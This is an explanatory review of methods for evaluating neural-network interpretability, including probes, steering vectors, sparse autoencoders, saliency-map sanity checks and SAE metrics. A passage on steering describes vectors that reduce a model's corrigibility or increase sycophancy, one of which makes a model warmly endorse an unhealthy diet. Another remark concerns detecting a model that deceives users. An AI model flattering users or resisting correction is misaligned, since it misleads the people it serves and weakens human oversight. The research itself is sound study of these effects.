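# Evaluating interpretability methods without ground truth about model internals

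## What interpretability methods claim, and why the claims are hard to check

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Engineers write the training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what the network does, so nobody designs the steps it carries out. An interpretability method produces a description of the network that a person can read, for example that certain words in the input mattered most, that a particular neuron responds to French text, or that a particular pattern of activity stands for a false statement.

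Such a description can be wrong, and there is usually no ground truth to check it against, meaning an independent and correct record of what the model computes internally. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes ground truth about the data, such as which properties make a picture a picture of a fish, from ground truth about the model, which is the set of properties its prediction depends on, sensible or not. The two can differ. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions image models that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. An explanation that points to the fingers is wrong about fish but right about the model, which is what interpretability methods aim to explain.

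### Activations, features and superposition

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which produces a vector of numbers called an activation. A language model produces one activation, often thousands of numbers long, for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. Interpreting an activation one number, or neuron, at a time is difficult because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a single neuron that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

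Researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the model supposedly represents, usually as a direction in the space of activations. On this view, an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions of a feature. The first, "any function of the input", includes mixtures such as cat-plus-car. The second, "any property people understand", excludes properties that a protein-folding model may represent but biologists have not discovered. They settled on the third, "a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron", but acknowledged that it is slightly circular. Three years later, Sharkey and colleagues still listed the nature of features among the field's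 open questions, so methods for finding features have no agreed target.

A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to each other. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks represent more features than that by letting the directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues showed this happening in very small networks, which they trained to compress five features of differing importance into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Overlap causes interference, because a reading taken along one direction also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is present. There is little interference if features seldom occur together, and a nonlinear step can filter out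 much of it. It is uncertain how far this carries over to large models, and Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the hypothesis is true or merely useful.

### Probes and steering vectors

A researcher looking for features can start from a concept and search for where the network represents it, or break the activations into parts and then ask what each part means. Linear probes and steering vectors are examples of the first approach.

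A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on activations to detect a labelled property. For example, given activations from true and false statements, training looks for a direction w and a threshold such that w·x is above the threshold only when the activation x came from a true statement. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the term "linear classifier probe" and found that the classes an image network was learning became easier to separate with each layer.

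A successful probe shows that a model's activations carry information correlated with a label, but not that the label correctly describes that information or that the model uses it. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) illustrates the labeling problem with sentences such as "The city of X is in Y". Among these sentences, truth correlated with the probability that the language model LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text (a correlation of 0.85). When the sentences included "not", the correlation was −0.63, because the model still assigned a high probability to "France" after "Paris is not in". A probe trained only on the sentences without "not" could therefore track probability, or the association between city and country, and still appear to detect truth.

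The same paper compared two ways of finding a truth direction, logistic regression and the difference in means. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, picks the direction that best separates true statements from false ones. If another feature overlaps with truth, the direction tilts away from that feature to avoid interference, which helps with sorting but gives a poor estimate of the truth direction. The difference in means is the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones. Marks and Tegmark found that the two methods sorted statements about equally well, so classification accuracy could not show which direction had more effect on the model's output. They tested this by changing activations along each direction, and the difference in means had the larger effect.

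Changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs is called steering. The common recipe uses the same subtraction:

v = (mean activation over examples with the concept) − (mean activation over examples without it)

x′ = x + k·v

where k sets the strength and a negative k pushes the other way. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built their examples in pairs. Both members of a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, and only the answer letter at the end differed. They averaged the differences over many pairs and added the result at every position after the user's prompt. For corrigibility, roughly a model's willingness to let people change it, the average probability of the matching answer in Llama 2 13B rose from 0.57 to 0.83 with k = 1 and fell to 0.45 with k = −1. For sycophancy, telling users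 what they want to hear, adding the vector did not help on the same kind of question (0.63 became 0.60). Yet in free conversation with the smaller 7B model, a sycophancy vector at double strength produced warm agreement that one should eat only dessert, and subtracting it produced a polite refusal to recommend the diet.

The weak point of a steering vector is the choice of examples used to compute it. When examples of a concept have no matched opposites, researchers commonly subtract the average activation over the whole dataset instead, as *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes. But the examples and the set they are compared with may also differ in length, syntax, answer format or the framing of the task, and *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that the vector may then encode these artifacts instead of the concept. Steering gives stronger evidence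 than a probe that a direction affects behaviour, but the direction's label still comes from the person who collected the examples.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and steering vectors can only find what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the standard form that Shu and colleagues set out, with x for the activation, it has an encoder, a decoder and a training loss:

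Encoder: z = ReLU(E·x + b)

Decoder: x̂ = D·z + c

Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + α·(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

Each entry of z is the activation of one unit of the SAE, called a latent. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most latents can be inactive. The columns of D are the dictionary directions. Each has length one, and there are many more of them than the activation has dimensions. E, b, D and c are all learned. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activation of the latents, weighted by α. A higher α leads to fewer active latents and a less accurate reconstruction. We call the units latents rather than features because we don't yet know whether they match real features of the model.

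An SAE with three latents and activations of two numbers is small enough to work through by hand. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses three features whose directions lie 120° apart in a plane: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose training has gone as well as possible, so the SAE has exactly these directions in both encoder and decoder, with b and c at zero. Let α be 0.1. If only the first feature is present, at level 2, the activation is (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the two negatives to zero, and the decoder returns (2, 0). The other rows of the table follow in the same way.

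| Features really present | Activation x | Latents z | Reconstruction x̂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 |
| 2, 1, 0 | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5, 0, 0 | (1.5, 0) | 0.75 + 0.15 = 0.9 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

With one feature present, the SAE gets everything right. With two, the second latent doesn't activate even though its feature is present, because interference from the first cancels it. With all three present at equal strength, the directions sum to zero, so no latent activates and the loss is zero.

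If the first dictionary direction pointed straight at (1.5, 0.87), a single latent firing at 1.73 would reproduce the middle row's activation exactly, with a loss of 0.17. The correct answer, two latents at levels 2 and 1, has a higher loss of 0.3. If those two features often appear together in that proportion, training can favour one latent for the combination over separate latents for each feature. Shi and colleagues make the general point that accurate reconstruction alone cannot distinguish between different accounts of the same activations.

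They also rank six claims a researcher might make about a feature, from weakest to strongest. The first is that the activation carries some information about a property. The second is that a stated kind of decoder can read the property accurately, which is the most a good probe can show. The third is that the method has recovered the feature's actual direction, and the fourth is that the model behaves the same when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The fifth is that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the pathway described, and the sixth is that the account predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. Evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the others.

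### Why the weights are not ground truth

Researchers lack ground truth about what a model's internals mean, even though anyone with access to the model can read every weight, record every activation and rerun the computation as often as they like. Neuroscientists have no comparable access to brains. The weights are enough to work out the model's output for any input, but not to tell which description of the computation in human terms is correct.

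One reason these claims are hard to check is that different weights can produce the same outputs. Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying a model's word vectors by an invertible matrix, and the weights that read them by its inverse, leaves every output unchanged. The individual coordinates then hold different numbers, so an earlier explanation of what the seventh coordinate means would no longer be correct.

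The other reason is that many descriptions can fit the same weights. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computed XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. "Either, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first" both describe XOR, but they are different procedures with identical results. The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still do the task after everything else is deleted, and found 85 that did it perfectly. They then assigned logic gates to each circuit's neurons in every way consistent with the activations, and found an average of about 536 readings per circuit. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms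 and searching for groups of neurons where swapping values had exactly the effects the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce it further. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the readings to one either.

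These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues grant that large language models may differ, though they think anyone who expects the problem to vanish with scale should show why. They also found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. The experiment shows that the criteria in use were too weak to single out one explanation, even with perfect access to the network and perfect scores. Stricter criteria might do better. Several explanations may also be acceptable for some purposes. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but predict the same results. Someone who wants explanations only to predict or control a model can likewise accept several, but someone who wants to know whether a model is deceiving its users, and by what steps, probably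 cannot.

### Plausible, faithful, useful

Much confusion in evaluating these methods comes from treating different properties as the same. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They worry about a case in which a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds right but does not describe how the model reached its answer.

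People cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspection, or supply correct explanations as labels, because they lack the understanding of the model that the explanation is meant to provide. Researchers therefore test for consequences that faithfulness should have. If an explanation names certain words as decisive, deleting them should change the output. If two inputs are nearly alike and get the same answer, their explanations should also be alike. Each test depends on an assumption about how models reason, and because every explanation simplifies, a determined critic can always find an input where the explanation fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue for grading how faithful explanations are instead of classifying them as faithful or unfaithful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies this graded view to recent tools that describe activations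 in ordinary sentences, and adds that a check counts only if it could have refuted the explanation.

A third property is usefulness, which is whether an explanation helps somebody do something. An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to show what its model relied on, but it actually highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users soon learn to trust predictions with sensible-looking highlights and distrust those with odd ones, so they make better decisions. The explanations pass a test of usefulness even though every one of them is false about the model. Conversely, a printout of all the model's weights is perfectly faithful but helps nobody.

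In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sort evaluations of usefulness into three levels, based on who takes part and what they do.

- Experts on real tasks: doctors diagnose patients with the explanation in hand, and the experimenter measures the diagnoses. A fair comparison includes explanations written by other people.
- Lay people on simple tasks: participants choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what change to the input would alter the output.
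- No people at all: a formal quantity, such as how few variables a model uses, stands in for the quality of the explanation.

The levels run from direct tests that take a lot of effort to indirect tests that take little. Asking people to choose the better of two explanations measures little besides plausibility, whereas asking them to predict the model's output at least ties the explanation to what the model does. The last level uses proxy scores, which are easy to compute and are assumed to track explanation quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought such scores most appropriate when experiments with people had already validated the kind of model in question, or when a method was too immature for such experiments. They left open which proxies suit which real applications.

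## Early warnings from image explanations, probes and a microprocessor, 2017–2022

Before large language models became the main subject of interpretability research, several groups tested whether popular methods for explaining complex systems worked. They kept finding methods that gave orderly, convincing results that had little connection to the system under study.

### A chip with a known design

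Researchers can work around the lack of ground truth by applying a method to a system that people already understand. Jonas and Kording did this with standard neuroscience methods in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and in Atari's early games console. Another team had photographed the chip and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors accurately enough for a simulation to run video games. Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor while the simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, then analysed the recordings as if they came from a brain.

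Electrical engineering students learn the correct explanation of how a microprocessor works. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and passes numbers between small stores called registers and an arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent by jamming each transistor in turn. In 1,565 cases nothing happened, in 1,560 no game would start, and in 186 exactly one game failed. Someone who didn't know the chip might conclude that it contains Donkey Kong transistors. In fact the transistors do simple jobs, such as forming part of an adder, that happened to matter for starting one game and not the others. The other methods did little better:

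| Method | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the last pixel drawn | Some transistors strongly "tuned" to brightness | The transistors shown have no direct role in brightness |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms resembling those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
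| Testing whether one region's past activity helps predict another's (Granger causality) | Some correct links, such as registers affecting the accumulator, which holds results | In one game it missed the link in the other direction |
| Compressing all activity into six patterns | Patterns that follow the chip's clock and its read/write signal | No account of how the chip processes instructions |

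Several of these findings are true, but together they don't amount to the textbook description. Jonas and Kording acknowledged that they had used the methods naively and on a narrow range of behaviour. The lesions would have been more informative, for instance, if they could have controlled which instruction the chip was running. Brains also differ from processors, but the chip is smaller and simpler, has no randomness and can be subjected to any experiment, so they saw little reason to expect the methods to do better on brains. They proposed using such systems to test methods in advance, and interpretability researchers later did something similar with models built so that the correct explanation was known.

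### Saliency maps from randomised networks

In image classification, the most common explanations were saliency maps, which score each pixel by its importance to the network's output. The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class changes when a pixel changes slightly. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated Gradients does much the same with gradients averaged along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided Backprop discards negative values while working backwards through the network. GradCAM makes a coarser map from the last convolutional layer, and Guided GradCAM multiplies that map by the one from Guided Backprop.

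Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map explaining what a network has learned should change if the learning is destroyed. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, with random numbers in 17 stages, working back from the output to the input, and compared the map with the original at each stage. In a second test, they trained smaller networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and compared their maps with those of normally trained networks.

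Gradients and GradCAM passed because their maps changed substantially when the weights were randomised. Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. The sign of each pixel's score, which shows whether the pixel counts for or against the class, became unrelated to the original almost as soon as the top layers were random. But the outline of a bird stayed visible for many more stages of randomisation, because multiplying by the input copies the image into the map whatever the gradient is. Some maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no network. A person who sees a bird's outline in a map can easily take it as evidence that the network recognised the bird.

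The test can rule a method out for some purposes. A map that stays the same when the weights change cannot help find a fault in those weights. But a pass shows only that the map depends on the model, not that it describes the model correctly. A program that seeded a random number generator with the weights and printed the resulting noise would pass. If two methods pass but give different maps, the test cannot show which one to believe. Adebayo and colleagues presented their work as a step towards more rigorous evaluation, not a verdict on existing methods.

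Researchers soon began designing methods to pass the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified gradient × input so that its maps no longer kept the outline of the image after randomisation. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the results depend partly on how the experimenter randomises the weights. The test is still used, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which applied it to a new type of image classifier.

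### Removing the important pixels

Another approach is to delete the pixels that a method ranks highest and see how much the network's accuracy falls. But a picture full of blanks is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may fail because the picture is strange and not because it has lost important information. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect by blanking out a random 90% of the pixels in pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A network trained on intact pictures then classified only 0.5% correctly. A network trained from scratch on pictures with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%, compared with 76.68% for intact pictures, so most of the information needed for classification was still there.

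They therefore proposed RemOve And Retrain, or ROAR. The experimenter replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour in both the training and test pictures, trains new networks on the result, and measures their accuracy. The lower the accuracy, the better the ranking. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of saliency methods on three datasets, training five networks for each condition. These are some of the ImageNet results with 90% of pixels removed:

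| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy after retraining (%) |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.53 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 |
| Gradients | 66.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 |

The three basic methods did worse than chance. One of them, gradients, had passed the randomisation test, so a method can depend on the model and still be a poor guide to which pixels matter. The two successful methods compute the gradient for 15 noisy copies of the picture. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of these gradients, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why this helped so much, but noticed that both methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the picture.

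Because ROAR retrains, it scores a different network from the one being explained. If a classifier relies on anglers' fingers to identify fish, a new network trained on pictures without the fingers can learn to recognise the fish instead. Its accuracy may then barely fall, so a map that correctly highlights the fingers gets a bad score. ROAR measures how much information about the label is left in the pictures, which is not quite the same as what the original model used.

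Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a way to exploit this. Blurring a saliency map improved its ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring uses only the map and so cannot add information about the model. The shape of the deleted area explains much of this improvement. On a dataset of bird photographs, deleting 90% of the pixels at random left a retrained network with 62.0% accuracy, but deleting a single random rectangle of the same size left 5.3%, though neither deletion used the model. VarGrad's advantage may therefore come partly from the compact areas it removes, and a fair random control for it would also remove compact areas.

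### Control tasks for probes

Probes have a related problem. A probe, whether linear or a small neural network, may score well because the activations represent the property, or because the probe has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, separated these possibilities with random labels. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe reads the activation for each word in a sentence and picks one of 45 tags, such as noun or adjective. In the control task, every distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears, so "dog" might always be an adverb. The language model has no reason to represent these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. They defined

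selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The larger probe could memorise almost any tags it was given, though accuracy on real tags alone would slightly favour it. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points.

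Selectivity also changed conclusions about the model. Linear probes identified parts of speech with nearly the same accuracy on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) and on an untrained network running on the same word vectors (96.3%), but selectivity was 31.4 for the second layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang concluded that probes on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words. Accuracy alone might have suggested that training had taught the second layer nothing about parts of speech.

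Other researchers agreed that probes need controls but disputed this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control task is unlike natural language because it always gives a word the same tag, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The task therefore favours a probe that only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model. It scored 74.48% on random tags, making it the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. This contradiction cast doubt on the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe.

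Researchers still use the idea, with controls suited to the task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run. Activations from earlier positions worked more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. The probes still scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

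### A neuron with several meanings

A common way to interpret a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they share. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this on the final layer of BERT, a language model from Google. The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each dataset on its own suggested a clear but different meaning for the neuron.

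An experiment tested how common this was. Pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained top-activating sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of neurons and for 14% of random sets, so the patterns were not purely imaginary. But they also found one for 82% of random directions in activation space, which nobody had any reason to think the model used. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

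Bolukbasi and colleagues traced this mainly to the geometry of BERT's activations. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences furthest along any direction within one dataset are often neighbours with something in common. Annotators also contributed to the effect, since some found patterns much more readily than others. Some directions did have a stable relationship to the text. Within a given dataset, about a quarter of the pairings of a neuron with a common word showed the word becoming steadily more or less frequent as activation rose, but only 1.9% showed this in all four datasets. They advised testing an interpretation on several datasets. The comparison with random directions became important again when researchers began to label the latents of sparse autoencoders from their top-activating examples.

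### Attribution methods against a known answer

Later research kept two checks from this work. One tests whether a result changes when the model changes, and the other tests whether it beats a random ranking, direction or network. Both can expose a bad method, but passing them does not show that a method is correct. To test correctness, researchers studying attribution methods, which score parts of an input by importance, have built artificial data for which they can calculate the correct scores.

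The framework of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues starts from FunnyBirds, a 2023 dataset of computer-drawn birds assembled from parts such as beaks and wings. The true importance of a part is the change in the model's output when the part is removed:

importance of a part = output for the whole bird − output for the bird without that part

The training data already include birds with missing parts, so these pictures resemble what the model was trained on. This addresses the problem that led Hooker and colleagues to retrain, while still scoring the model being explained. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the approach to silhouettes, time series and tables of numbers, and compared nine attribution methods with the calculated answers.

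None of the methods did well throughout. On silhouettes, Integrated Gradients and a related method called DeepLIFT had the best average overlap with the true importance scores, at 0.38, where 1 is a perfect match. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered inputs, had the lowest, at 0.29. But LIME scored highest, at 0.93, on a second measure, which tests how well a method separates important regions from unimportant ones. Integrated Gradients scored 0.51 on that measure, about the same as guessing. On time series the best overlap was 0.52, while on tabular data plain gradients reached 0.98.

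That last result is partly due to how the test defines the correct answer. For tabular data, the importance of a number is the change in output when it drops by one small step, which is almost the definition of a gradient. Removing one part at a time also has a known weakness. If the model can identify a bird from either the beak or the wings, removing one changes little, so both appear unimportant. Even with artificial data and full access to the model, evaluators have to define "important" before they have a correct answer to compare with. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues recommend using such tests alongside evaluation in real applications, where the data are less tidy and the correct scores are unknown.

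## Scores for sparse autoencoders: reconstruction, sparsity and readable descriptions, 2023–2024

The first people to train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on language models had no correct list of features to compare their latents with, because nobody can calculate one. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model. Some latents responded to specific kinds of text. One fired mainly on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent.

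The researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, wanted a single measure of whether an SAE was working, like test error in most of machine learning, but after some time searching they found nothing satisfactory. One candidate measured the total information in the SAE and the data, but SAEs with hundreds of latents active at once could score better than sparser ones. They combined several checks instead: reading latents by hand, counting how often latents fired, measuring reconstruction error, and trying the method on toy models with known features. They trusted human judgement most. A blinded annotator scored 412 samples from 162 latents and neurons on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for latents.

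Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) developed SAEs at about the same time, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Later SAEs had millions of latents, too many for anyone to read by hand. A program can compute reconstruction error and sparsity without a person reading the latents, and in 2024 these became the usual measures for ranking SAEs.

### Measuring reconstruction and sparsity

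Four numbers recur in this research:

- Mean squared error is the reconstruction error from the training loss, ‖x − x̂‖², averaged over many activations.
- Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of that error to the error from always guessing the average activation. A perfect SAE gets 1, and an SAE that always outputs the average gets 0.
- L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. A lower L0 means a sparser SAE.
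- Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

The loss in the last of these is the language model's own. It is high when the model gives little probability to the token that actually comes next. *SAEBench* (2025), a later collection of tests for SAEs, gives the formula as

loss recovered = (H* − H0) / (Horig − H0)

where Horig is the model's ordinary loss, H* is its loss with the reconstruction in place, and H0 is its loss when the experimenter sets the activation to zero.

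Suppose Horig is 3.0, H* is 3.2 and H0 is 10. Loss recovered is then (3.2 − 10) / (3.0 − 10), or 97%, even though a rise of 0.2 in the loss (in natural-log units) means that the model typically gives the correct token about 18% less probability than before. The score is high mainly because H0 is so large. If zeroing the activation had raised the loss only to 4, the same 0.2 rise would have scored 80%.

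*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) describes an SAE with 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4, that recovered 98.2% of the loss. Gao and colleagues thought it more informative to ask how much compute it would take to train a model from scratch to the same loss as GPT-4 running on the SAE's reconstructions. By that measure, the loss matched a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

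### Competing for a better trade-off

Because sparser SAEs reconstruct less accurately, researchers trained each type of SAE at several levels of sparsity and plotted reconstruction against L0. A new type counted as an improvement if it reconstructed more accurately than the old one at the same L0.

Researchers first targeted shrinkage, a side effect of the standard penalty on total activation. Suppose a single latent should fire at 1 and the penalty weight α is 1. If the latent fires at z, the training loss is (1 − z)² + z, which is lowest at z = 0.5, so the SAE outputs half the true value. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) fixed this by determining which latents fire separately from how strongly they fire. Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty and kept only the k largest latents, a design called TopK. A month later,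 *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold.

| Type | Which latents fire | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gated | Those that a separate calculation selects; the penalty applies only to this calculation | About half as many active latents as a standard SAE for similar reconstruction |
| TopK | The k largest, so the designer sets L0 directly | Better reconstruction than a standard SAE at the same L0, and similar to Gated |
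| JumpReLU | Those above their own threshold; training penalises L0 itself | Better than Gated and at least as good as TopK |

These gains on the chosen scores did not produce latents that people found easier to understand. For *Jumping Ahead*, five people rated how interpretable 405 latents from 81 SAEs were, and their ratings showed no clear difference between the three types of SAE. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took this as reassurance that better reconstruction had not made latents harder to read. With about 135 ratings per type, the study could have missed a modest difference, but it gave no reason to think that better reconstruction at a given sparsity made latents more interpretable. The team described the principled evaluation of SAEs as in its infancy, and did not know how well their measures tracked what makes an SAE useful.

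The scores became standard anyway. *Llama Scope* (2024), a large set of SAEs for the language model Llama 3.1 8B, called the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction a canonical metric. Gao and colleagues had warned that improving this trade-off was not the goal, and they tried other measures. For example, they tested whether any single latent could sort the examples in each of 61 labelled datasets, which covered properties such as sentiment and language. SAEs with more latents generally did better. Raising L0 also helped up to a point, but it made the latents harder to explain as simple patterns of words. Choosing these datasets meant assuming that the properties people find natural are also natural for the model.

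L0 is an average, so it also doesn't show how often individual latents fire. If an SAE has 100 latents that each fire on 10% of tokens, its L0 is 10, the average number of latents active per token. In another SAE with 100 latents, 5 fire on every token and the other 95 each fire on about 5% of tokens. L0 is again about 10, but about half of the latents active on a typical token are always on, so their firing doesn't help distinguish one token from another.

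Real SAEs have a milder form of this problem. In *Jumping Ahead*, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did, and these latents tended to be harder to interpret. They made up at most 0.06% of the dictionary. In a dictionary of 131,072 latents, however, that is about 79, enough to supply about eight or more of the latents active on an average token. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind traced these latents to the training penalty. Penalising L0 controls only how often latents fire on average, so some can fire constantly as long as others rarely do.

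### From a good score to the model's features

Ranking SAEs this way makes sense if an SAE that reconstructs activations well with few latents has found the model's features. That inference depends on four premises:

1. Each activation is a sum of feature directions, with only a few features present at once.
2. Whatever the reconstruction leaves out matters little to the model.
3. No other dictionary scores better than one made of the model's own features.
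4. Training finds the best-scoring dictionary, or something close to it.

Some evidence supports the idea that activations are sums of a few directions. Bricken and colleagues found latents that fired in a recognisable context and also changed the model's output in a matching way, although training had used no information about the output. But these sums may not capture everything in the activations. As Gao and colleagues enlarged their SAEs, the reconstruction error fell along a curve that fitted much better when they included an error term that would remain at any size. They suggested that activations might also contain other kinds of structure, or plain noise. Other research has reported features that no single direction can represent.

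The GPT-4 result counts against the assumption that the missing part is unimportant, at least for that model and SAE. But Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed sparsity, SAEs with lower reconstruction error did less damage to the model's predictions, and that this relationship was regular. Bricken and colleagues expected a long tail of rare features, so that each further gain in loss recovered would need more latents than the one before. Rare features contribute little to an average loss, even if they matter a great deal when they occur.

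The model's own features do not always score best. Gao and colleagues pointed out that an SAE with unlimited latents could assign a separate one to every possible activation. It would reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of 1, the best possible score, but would reveal nothing about the parts that make up each activation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that when two features always occur together, a method trained only to reconstruct cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions. These are extreme cases, but similar problems occur in ordinary SAEs.

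### Splitting and absorption

Bricken and colleagues noticed that larger dictionaries divide features more finely, which they called feature splitting. In their smallest SAE, with 512 latents, one latent fired on base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Three latents did so in the SAE with 4,096, and many more did in the one with 16,384. Feature splitting makes it hard to say how many features the model has, but it need not mislead anyone, because each of the finer latents can still have a clear meaning. Bricken and colleagues thought a small dictionary might serve as a summary of a larger one.

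In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used a spelling task to discover absorption, a problem related to splitting but more troublesome. They asked the language model Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of words, so they always knew the right answer. They trained a linear probe for each letter and looked for the SAE latent that best matched the probe.

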